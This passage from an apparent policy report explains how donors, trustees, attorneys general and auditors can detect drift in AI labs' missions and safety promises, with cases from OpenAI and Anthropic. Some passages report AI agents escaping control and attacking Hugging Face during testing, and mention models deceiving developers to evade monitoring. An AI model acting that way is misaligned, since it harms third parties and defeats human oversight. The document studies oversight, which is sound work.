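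| Serious faults stop a release | Models released with an unresolved fault that testers rated severe | None | Every release | Minutes of the board's safety committee |
| Safety work keeps up with growth | Safety researchers as a share of research staff | At least 15% | 31 December | Payroll count for the board |

Management can game any of these measures. It could give testers the model for a month but nobody to answer their questions, or reach 15% by renaming ordinary engineers "safety researchers". Using four measures helps, because a lab that has only renamed its engineers still has to supply the chip-hours. But the baseline also has to define its terms, so that management can't redefine "safety research" in a bad quarter. Donors could get most of the sources in the last column only if they had negotiated a right to them.

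The overseer should also save a dated copy of every version of every document, since a lab can edit a web page without telling anyone. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, demonstrates a simple way to compare versions. He put the mission statement from each of OpenAI's tax filings into git, a tool programmers use to track changes, so that anyone can see which words changed from one year to the next. He built this archive afterwards and gave the entries artificial dates to match the filings, which works because anyone can look up the public tax forms again. An overseer needs to copy a web page at the time, because it may later disappear.

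At fixed intervals, say every six months, the overseer compares the lab's current promises and conduct with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small cuts add up. If a lab promises 30 days of testing and trims the period by 10% in each of six revisions, about 16 days remain. An overseer who looks only at the latest change and tolerates anything under 15% will never object, even though the lab has cut testing almost in half.

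### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use this description when judging whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) gives OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024. There were six wordings, so the statement changed five times, not six as the title says. The first wording made five promises: OpenAI would benefit humanity as a whole, free itself from any need for financial return, help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and evenly, and openly share its plans and capabilities.

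| Tax year | Main change | Original promises left |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | First wording | Five |
| 2018 and 2019 | OpenAI drops the promise to share its plans and capabilities | Four |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | Four |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build and deploy AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it | Four |
| 2022 and 2023 | OpenAI adds the word "safely" | Four |
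| 2024 | OpenAI keeps only the benefit to "all of humanity" | One |

The biggest change came last, and anyone who compared the filing for 2024 with the one for 2023 would have seen it. They would have missed the loss of openness, one of the two conditions Musk says he attached to his donations, because that came in the filing for 2018. The filing for 2024 came out in November 2025. If the one for 2018 followed a similar timetable, a donor could have read it by about the end of 2019, well before the cut-off date that defeated Musk's claim.

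Reading the whole series also corrects some of the criticism. Gioino writes that "safely" was in every earlier filing, but in the article's own list it appears only in 2022 and 2023, although "safe AI" goes back to 2016. OpenAI's safety wording therefore became stronger for two years before it disappeared. The final wording wasn't new, since OpenAI's charter of April 2018 already defined the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and covered safety in a separate passage. OpenAI says its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

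That explanation is plausible for "safely". It is less convincing for the promise to be free of any need for financial return, because OpenAI's conduct changed in the same direction. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured. An overseer has much better evidence of drift when a lab's wording and funding change in the same direction than when only one does.

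In *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, Ebrahim recounts noticing the missing word while reading the latest form. This suggests that OpenAI's official overseers were not reading closely, or at least that they said little in public.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company pledged to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. This pledge was much harder to check than it looked, even though it had the number and deadline that overseers would want in a baseline entry.

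The 20% applied to the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and OpenAI did not publish how much that was. If it was 100 units and the company had 1,000 two years later, the pledge would come to 20 units, or 2% of the new total, though a casual reader might have expected 20%. The pledge also ran until July 2027, so OpenAI could deliver very little in the first few years and still say it was on course. Nobody had promised to report how much computing power the team received.

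OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it never got close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI broke the spirit of its pledge, but it rests largely on unnamed sources, and the usage logs that could settle it are private. In 2023 an overseer could have asked how many chip-hours the team would get each quarter and who would confirm it.

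### What labs removed from their safety policies, and what they added

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as someone using its models to build biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2026 and summarises what changed, which is more than OpenAI did for its mission statement. The page also offers copies with the changes marked for four of the revisions, but not for version 3.0 (February 2026), which Anthropic calls a "comprehensive rewrite", so overseers have to compare that version with the old text themselves.

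The main loss in version 3.0 was the promise to pause training if safety measures fell behind. The original policy said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, shows that the promise had been weakening for some time. At first Anthropic allowed itself an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor heading for global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. An overseer who compared version 3.0 only with its predecessor would therefore have underestimated how far the company had moved since 2023.

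Anthropic also dropped its own promise to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, and instead recommended this protection for the whole industry. In return, it promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and published a roadmap of safety goals. It also promised to make a significant effort to match competitors' safeguards if they proved more effective at a similar cost. Anthropic justified the changes by arguing that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

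Whether this is drift depends partly on how people read the original promise. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. A commenter on the same post replied that the old policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but changed their minds, because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Since Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, it looks more like an open change of policy than drift. A baseline should therefore record who approved each change and why, and should list the old promise as withdrawn instead of deleting it. Overseers can then judge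 each change on its merits and still see how many promises have been withdrawn.

Overseers could easily miss two smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The extension matters more than the delay, because it doubled the time allowed between tests. The second change concerned models that can do AI research. The old policy required Anthropic to make a detailed safety case once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

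The timing looks bad, though Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground. The company also had a reasonable argument against the old thresholds. Reaching one would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to say it had reached one. Any measure can have this problem if the lab both takes the measurement and suffers from a bad result. Removing the threshold removes that incentive, but overseers also lose the warning it provided. They would do better to keep the threshold and have someone other than the lab decide whether the lab has crossed it.

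OpenAI's counterpart is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The revision added reports on how well safeguards work and removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tests for before a release, on the grounds that its usage rules could deal with it better. It also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that the overall risk would not rise much. Anthropic had added a similar exception to its own policy six months earlier. Someone who kept a baseline for both companies would have noticed that each was making its promises depend more on the other's behaviour.

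### Scoring labs against their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments that companies made to the US government starting in 2023, then graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

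A zero here means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The company may still have protected its models, and a company with good security has some reason to keep the details quiet. A high score covers only the promises on the list. The eight promises did not include the 20% pledge, so OpenAI could lead the table whether or not it kept that pledge. Overseers can use the same scoring guide, but they need to add the promises their own lab made.

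For its AI Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The panel grades companies against its own view of good practice, so a lab could keep every promise and still get a low grade. A change in a lab's grade is also weak evidence of drift, because the Institute revises its indicators between editions.

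### Promises too vague to break

The scorecards leave out the mission, which is too vague to score. Putting "safely" back into OpenAI's mission statement would help only a little, because people would still disagree about what counts as safe.

Anthropic's roadmap has the opposite problem. Its goals are fairly specific, but the company describes them as "no hard commitments". In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on improving its safeguards. Outsiders can't read the report, but an overseer at least knows to ask for it. Even if a lab is free to abandon a specific goal, that goal is often more useful for detecting drift than a promise so vague that no conduct could break it.

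An overseer can sometimes make a vague promise checkable before anyone needs to rely on it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but doesn't say who would estimate that chance or decide which projects qualify. If OpenAI and its overseers agreed that a named panel of forecasters would publish an estimate every January, the promise would have a measure, a threshold, a date and a source. They would still have to agree on which rivals shared OpenAI's values, which would be much easier before one of them was ahead.

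## Securing rights to information before they are needed

A baseline lists a source of evidence for every promise, such as usage logs or committee minutes, and management usually controls those sources. If management can refuse to hand them over, the overseer again has to rely on reassurances. Even a powerful overseer can start from that position. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, legally represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's charity, in this case all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she opened her review in October 2024 "in reaction to news" that OpenAI planned to restructure.

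An overseer should be able to demand regular figures that track the promises in the baseline, the records behind those figures, interviews with the staff who produced them, and warning before any change that would be hard to undo. It should ask for these rights when the lab wants something, such as a donation, an investment or an official's approval. In 2025, two attorneys general obtained promises from OpenAI that no donor had obtained, because OpenAI wanted them not to object to its restructuring.

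### Why silence means more when management could have answered

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, showed why a refusal to answer can be evidence. They found that when sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it, and buyers think carefully, every seller except the worst will disclose it.

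The same reasoning applies to a lab that promised its safety team a certain amount of computing power. In an invented example, the team is equally likely to have received 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that amount. If the overseer assumed that a silent lab had delivered the average, 50%, labs that had delivered 75% or 100% would gain by proving it. The average for the remaining labs, at 0%, 25% and 50%, would be 25%, so the lab at 50% would also gain by proving its figure. The average for the last two would be 12.5%, so the lab at 25% would do the same. The overseer can conclude that a silent lab delivered nothing.

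This works only if the lab can easily prove its figure, cannot fake the proof, and the overseer knows it has the figure. Ronald Dye dropped the last assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody at the lab logged computing power by team. A lab that delivered 0% or 25% can then stay silent and pass for one that doesn't know. Five out of seven silent labs have no figure, so the overseer's best estimate for a silent lab is about 39%, which is far too high for the labs that are hiding something. If the chance of ignorance falls to 10%, only the lab at 0% stays silent, and the estimate drops to about 18%.

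An overseer should get the lab to commit to keeping measurements before asking it to report them. OpenAI's silence about its 20% compute pledge proved little, because the pledge didn't require it to log or publish the safety team's share.

In these models, nobody has a right to an answer, and labs disclose because silence looks bad. A right to information helps because it removes some innocent explanations for silence, such as an executive being too busy to reply to donors, and because it can specify what counts as proof. A lab may still have a real security reason to withhold a document. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no report were not sceptical enough about the reason (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). An overseer is less likely to make this mistake after agreeing in advance what a refusal will mean.

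### Where an overseer can get such rights

A donor has to secure rights to information by contract. A gift agreement can require reports and let the donor stop paying if they don't arrive, which works best when the donor pays in instalments. Musk, who paid quarterly, could have made each payment depend on receiving the last quarter's figures.

Directors get the broadest right to information without having to negotiate for it. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as a director. A board observer, who attends meetings without a vote, has no such right and sees only what an agreement provides. Trustees' rights also depend mainly on the wording of their trust deed and the company's charter.

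Shareholders can also use section 220, which is how they obtained the records behind the Blue Bell and Boeing cases. They need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, and must show some credible basis for suspecting it. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed what they can ordinarily get to mostly formal documents: the charter and bylaws, board minutes, papers given to the board, recent financial statements and directors' answers to independence questionnaires. They must describe their purpose and the records "with reasonable particularity". To get anything further, such as emails, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

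The change has little effect on a claim that a board never discussed safety, because the minutes would show that. It makes it much harder to support a claim that executives said one thing and planned another, because a shareholder would now struggle to get anything like Greg Brockman's private notes before suing. The legislature did anticipate that companies might avoid inspection by keeping no minutes, and it allowed courts to order them to produce the functional equivalent. Section 220 gives donors to the OpenAI Foundation no inspection rights, because they own no shares and a donation doesn't make them members of the charity.

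Securities law requires a listed company to publish annual and quarterly reports and to announce certain major events within four business days, so everyone gets the information at once. On 7 October 2026, loops could only guess what was in the agreement that governs Anthropic's Trust, because it was private. Nineteen days later, Anthropic filed the agreement with its prospectus, as one of the 33 exhibits described in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Another company's filing can also help. When the chipmaker Cerebras, which does business with OpenAI, applied to go public, its filing disclosed shares held by several OpenAI leaders, including Altman and Brockman. According to ArcaMax, a coalition named EyesOnOpenAI then wrote to California's attorney general alleging self-dealing.

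But securities law is about what matters to investors. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Pressure to meet such targets could pull a lab away from its mission. Anthropic blacked out the targets, as the rules allow for information that a company considers confidential and not material. The Securities and Exchange Commission also doesn't vouch for what companies publish. The front page of Anthropic's prospectus states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

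### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained three kinds of access to information in a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed on 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). Neither side can end the memorandum alone.

One is advance notice. The nonprofit must write to Bonta at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the nonprofit's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice must include every material fact. An incomplete notice doesn't count as filed, so it doesn't start the 21 days. Bonta may ask for more information and hire experts to review the transaction, and the nonprofit pays their reasonable costs. The terms give him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop a change.

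Bonta's office is also entitled to meet senior people from the company every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI agrees an agenda with the office beforehand and must supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The company must also publish a report on its progress at least once a year.

The memorandum also gives the nonprofit's safety committee better access. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and board committees, and receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must warn Bonta before any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't specify how far in advance. The chair's access covers only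 what management shares with the board, so if management kept a failed test from the company's directors, the terms would not entitle the chair to see it.

Jennings announced similar terms in Delaware, where she had hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser for the review. According to her announcement, she will receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The announcement does not specify how many days.

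The 21-day notice deals almost entirely with legal structure and control. It would not cover a repeat of OpenAI's 2019 transfer of staff and intellectual property, or a halving of its safety testing. Those changes might come up at a quarterly meeting, but only if Bonta's office knew to ask. The memorandum also sets no fine, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It says Bonta is "expressly and solely relying" on what OpenAI told him. He still has some leverage, because his agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having left out no material fact.

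Critics disagreed about the value of the terms. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charity's mission. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His point also applies to information rights, because the safety chair can attend every board meeting without changing anything.

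Bonta needed stronger powers within a year. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Johnson (*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

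These are one side's allegations, and less than seven weeks is a short time for a large company to hand over its records. But whatever OpenAI said at the quarterly meetings, Bonta's office thought it had to compel disclosure, and it learned of far more incidents than the public had. Bonta sued for unfair competition and public nuisance instead of breach of the memorandum. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of the 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by both the Foundation and the company, the penalty would be $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts sometimes count a violation for every person misled, which could make the penalty much larger.

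### What Anthropic's trustees are entitled to know

The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main right to information is advance notice of certain major actions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* traces this right to "protective provisions" attached to the Trust's special class of shares, but doesn't specify how many days' notice is required or any penalty for failing to give it. The front page of the October 2026 prospectus mentions no right to documents.

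Notice of major transactions is a poor way to detect gradual drift because it covers only the large steps. Anthropic's safety policy partly filled this gap for a time. Under the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, executives who decided to go ahead with a model after assessing its capabilities had to share the decision and the underlying report with the board and the Trust before proceeding. This right was useful because it was tied to a recurring event and included the evidence. But the board could change the policy after only consulting the Trust, whereas a right in the charter is much harder to remove.

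The trustees may have a better tool than any of these provisions, because the Trust is a shareholder and should be able to demand board minutes and papers under section 220, even though its special shares pay nothing. Its appointees on the board can inspect much more, though as directors they owe the company confidentiality. Trustees who want routine access to test results would do better to get it written into the charter while they have the power to replace directors than to ask for it during a dispute.

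### What the law makes labs disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from using their models internally.

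The developer also has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to that office, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report many of the 80 incidents it acknowledged to Bonta. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about catastrophic risk. However, no official checks a report before the lab publishes it.

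SB 53 still helps overseers detect drift, because it turns a voluntary safety policy into one that a lab must follow and cannot quietly edit. The lab can weaken the policy openly, though.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in early 2026 to bring it close to California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours after the developer determines that one has happened. Developers must report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

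The EU's AI Act goes further, because officials can check what they receive. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives more detailed requirements, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and a report on each model by the time they release it, though some delay is allowed. They report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious security breach such as the theft of a model within five, a death within ten, and other serious harm within fifteen.

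The Commission can also demand documents, have independent experts test a model, and fine a provider for supplying misleading information. These powers make it risky for a lab to report a false figure, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires.

| Instrument | Who receives the information | What triggers it | Deadline | Penalty | Who checks the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's terms for OpenAI | Attorney general | Change of control, mission or the nonprofit's rights; move out of state | 21 days before the nonprofit consents | No fine; a court can settle disputes | The attorney general's experts, for these notices |
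| Delaware's terms for OpenAI | Attorney general | Significant governance changes | In advance | None announced | No check announced |
| Anthropic's charter | The Trust | Certain major actions | In advance | No fine; the Trust can remove its directors | The trustees |
| SB 53 | The public; emergency services office | New model; changed framework; critical incident | At release; 30 days; 15 days or 24 hours | Up to $1 million per violation | Nobody beforehand; the attorney general can sue |
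| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The public; new state office | Much as in SB 53 | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The new office can review reports; the attorney general can sue |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office; national authorities for incidents | New model; changed framework; serious incident | At release; 5 business days; 2 to 15 days | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission, which can test the model |

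All three laws address dangerous models, not missions. They also protect or encourage insiders who report concerns, and the EU code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. But a lab could move its researchers out of its charity, stop sharing its work and spend nothing on the public without having to report it to anyone under these laws. An overseer concerned with the mission therefore still needs a contract, a charter or a negotiated settlement to secure rights to that information.

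### A model clause and how management could defeat it

A donor could put the clause below in a gift agreement, and an attorney general could adapt it for a settlement. The numbers are examples, and a small donor would have to accept weaker terms.

1. The lab keeps a dated log of every measure in the baseline for ten years. If it has no figure for a measure, it tells the overseer and starts recording within 30 days.
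2. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the lab reports the figure for each promise, any change in how it counts, and where the underlying record is.
3. The lab gives 30 days' written notice before it moves staff, intellectual property or control away from the mission-bound body, withdraws a safety promise or shortens testing. It reports a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. A notice that omits a material fact does not count.
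4. Within ten business days of a request, the lab produces the underlying records and lets the overseer interview any employee without a manager present.
5. If the lab refuses a request, it gives its reason in writing, with the date and the name of the executive who decided. If it misses a deadline without answering, the overseer records a refusal on that date and sends a copy to the full board.
6. The overseer may share what it receives with the other overseers named in a schedule, who accept the same duty of confidentiality.
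7. As far as state law allows, no limitations period starts because of a report until 90 days after the lab has delivered it in full, and time spent disputing a request does not count.

The first item addresses Dye's problem, and the fifth makes a refusal usable as evidence. A dated refusal with a name on it makes it harder for executives to argue years later that the overseer never asked, or that nobody senior knew. The lab may have a good reason to refuse, for instance if a document describes how to bypass its security. The overseer can then ask for a redacted version or let an independent expert read the original. The overseer can also check the recorded reasons to see whether the lab gives the same excuse every quarter.

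Management can comply with most information rights by sending more than an overseer can read. Anthropic's prospectus runs to more than 330 pages before the financial statements, and Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate that no one will read, though he adds that the important parts still matter. An overseer with two staff could spend three months on one delivery. The second item therefore ties each figure to a promise in the baseline and requires management only to say where the remaining information is.

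Summaries have the opposite fault. OpenAI's yearly report has to "demonstrate its progress", which presumes there is some. In Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, management also assesses the company's success, though the trustees add a commentary at the end (Anthropic 2026). SB 53 relies on summaries too, including those of internal risk assessments. A summary is a reasonable place to start, but without access to the underlying records, an overseer has something close to a reassurance from management. Under the fourth item, an overseer could pick two figures at random each quarter and ask for the logs. The lab couldn't know in advance which figures it would have to prove, even if it passed every time.

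Confidentiality is harder to fix. Suppose a lab tells its trustees that safety research gets 20% of computing power, meaning the power available to researchers, and tells an attorney general that it gets 5%, meaning all the power the company uses. Both figures could be true, but anyone who saw them together would ask why the trustees got the flattering one. Few overseers can currently make that comparison, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law, companies can demand confidentiality from shareholders who use section 220, and directors can't freely pass board papers to outsiders. Labs have some good reasons for confidentiality, since a leaked security report could help an attacker. The sixth item therefore allows sharing only among named overseers. Frazier has proposed a more drastic solution, a federal charter for the leading labs that would replace oversight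 by various state officials with a single well-funded authority. That would put the information in one place, but nobody else would be able to notice if the authority believed what management told it.

The seventh item protects the overseer's own claim, since receiving a report can amount to inquiry notice. A donor who received the report on 1 March but didn't open it until September could lose six months of a three-year limitation period if the important fact was in a footnote on page 212. As with any tolling agreement, the lab's executives and major investors should sign too. The 90 days don't excuse an overseer who finds something alarming in the first week and does nothing. A donor who has no one to read quarterly reports should ask for fewer of them.

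## Commissioning an audit that management cannot steer

An overseer who can see a lab's records still needs to know whether they are accurate. Few donors could interpret a log of computing power, and a trustee who can might not notice that it omits a data centre. In an audit, outsiders examine non-public information and judge whether the lab's claims are true. But if management chooses the question, the auditor or the wording of the answer, the audit is only another reassurance from management. The overseer should therefore settle seven things in advance: the claim to test, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, which standard applies, who sees the draft, what the public gets to read, and what happens after a bad finding.

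### The claim

No auditor can test whether a lab "is true to its mission", so the overseer should pick specific claims for the audit to test, such as that the board's safety committee received every severe test result before each release in 2026. The overseer should choose these claims from the baseline without management's help, because management will prefer the ones it can easily prove.

The audited claim should also cover the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit can be accurate about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. A lab runs many models at once, including unreleased ones and versions with looser safeguards for particular customers, so a clean result for its best-known product is little evidence about the rest. An auditor of a mission can likewise examine too little of the organization. In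 2020 the accounts of OpenAI's nonprofit could have been in perfect order even though its staff and nearly all its technology had moved to another company.

### Who picks and pays: the Gujarat experiment

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the pollution regulator.

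Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. Auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification. But the plants hired and paid the auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average (then roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

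The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool, rather than the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
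4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously between 75% and 100% of the limit.

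| Late in the second year | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Assigned auditors still misreported some results, but false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. So the new system didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms. This gives overseers a reason not to rely on an auditor's reputation alone.

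About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

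Only the worst polluters seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised that change. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency, even with re-checks.

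### What carries over to AI labs

The overseer should pick the auditor, and the lab should pay through a third party. California's terms for OpenAI come close to this for certain changes, since the attorney general chooses the experts and the nonprofit covers their costs. Suppose six labs each paid $1.5 million a year into an independent fund. The fund could assign each lab a $1 million audit, spend $1.2 million on having other auditors repeat a fifth of the work, and keep $1.8 million for administration and bonuses. Overseers can also learn from an audit's price. If a lab announces a thorough audit that cost a tenth of what the work requires, the auditor probably skipped most of it.

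To re-check an audit, the engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney. An AI lab may have changed its model within ten days, so it would have to keep a frozen copy of the model and logs that the first auditor used.

Two competent engineers measuring the same pollution should get roughly the same reading, because there is a correct value. Whether a model would deceive its developer is partly a matter of judgement, and two auditors who share a bad method will agree even if they are wrong. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore suit countable claims, such as days of testing or hours of computing power, much better than verdicts on safety.

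There are also far fewer labs than factories. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. An auditor that divided its work equally among six labs would get about 17% of its revenue from each, which is above the 10% or 15% that other fields treat as a threat to independence. Random assignment is also somewhat less effective when a lab knows it will always get one of the same three firms. Since auditors need time to learn how a lab works, each assignment might have to last several years, which gives the two sides time to become friendly.

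Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors, and an AI lab is very different from a textile mill. But the auditor's conflict of interest is the same, and it is probably no weaker when the client is one of the richest companies in the world.

### What the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a rigorous outside check on whether developers' safety and security claims are true, and whether their products and conduct meet relevant standards. Auditors must have "deep, secure access" to non-public information. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At each higher level, auditors get more access, spend longer on the audit and take less on trust. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

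| Level | Access and time | What it can establish | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with one system, some internal documents and the company's written statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
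| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal records, deeper access to key systems and interviews across the company | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; material misstatements | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
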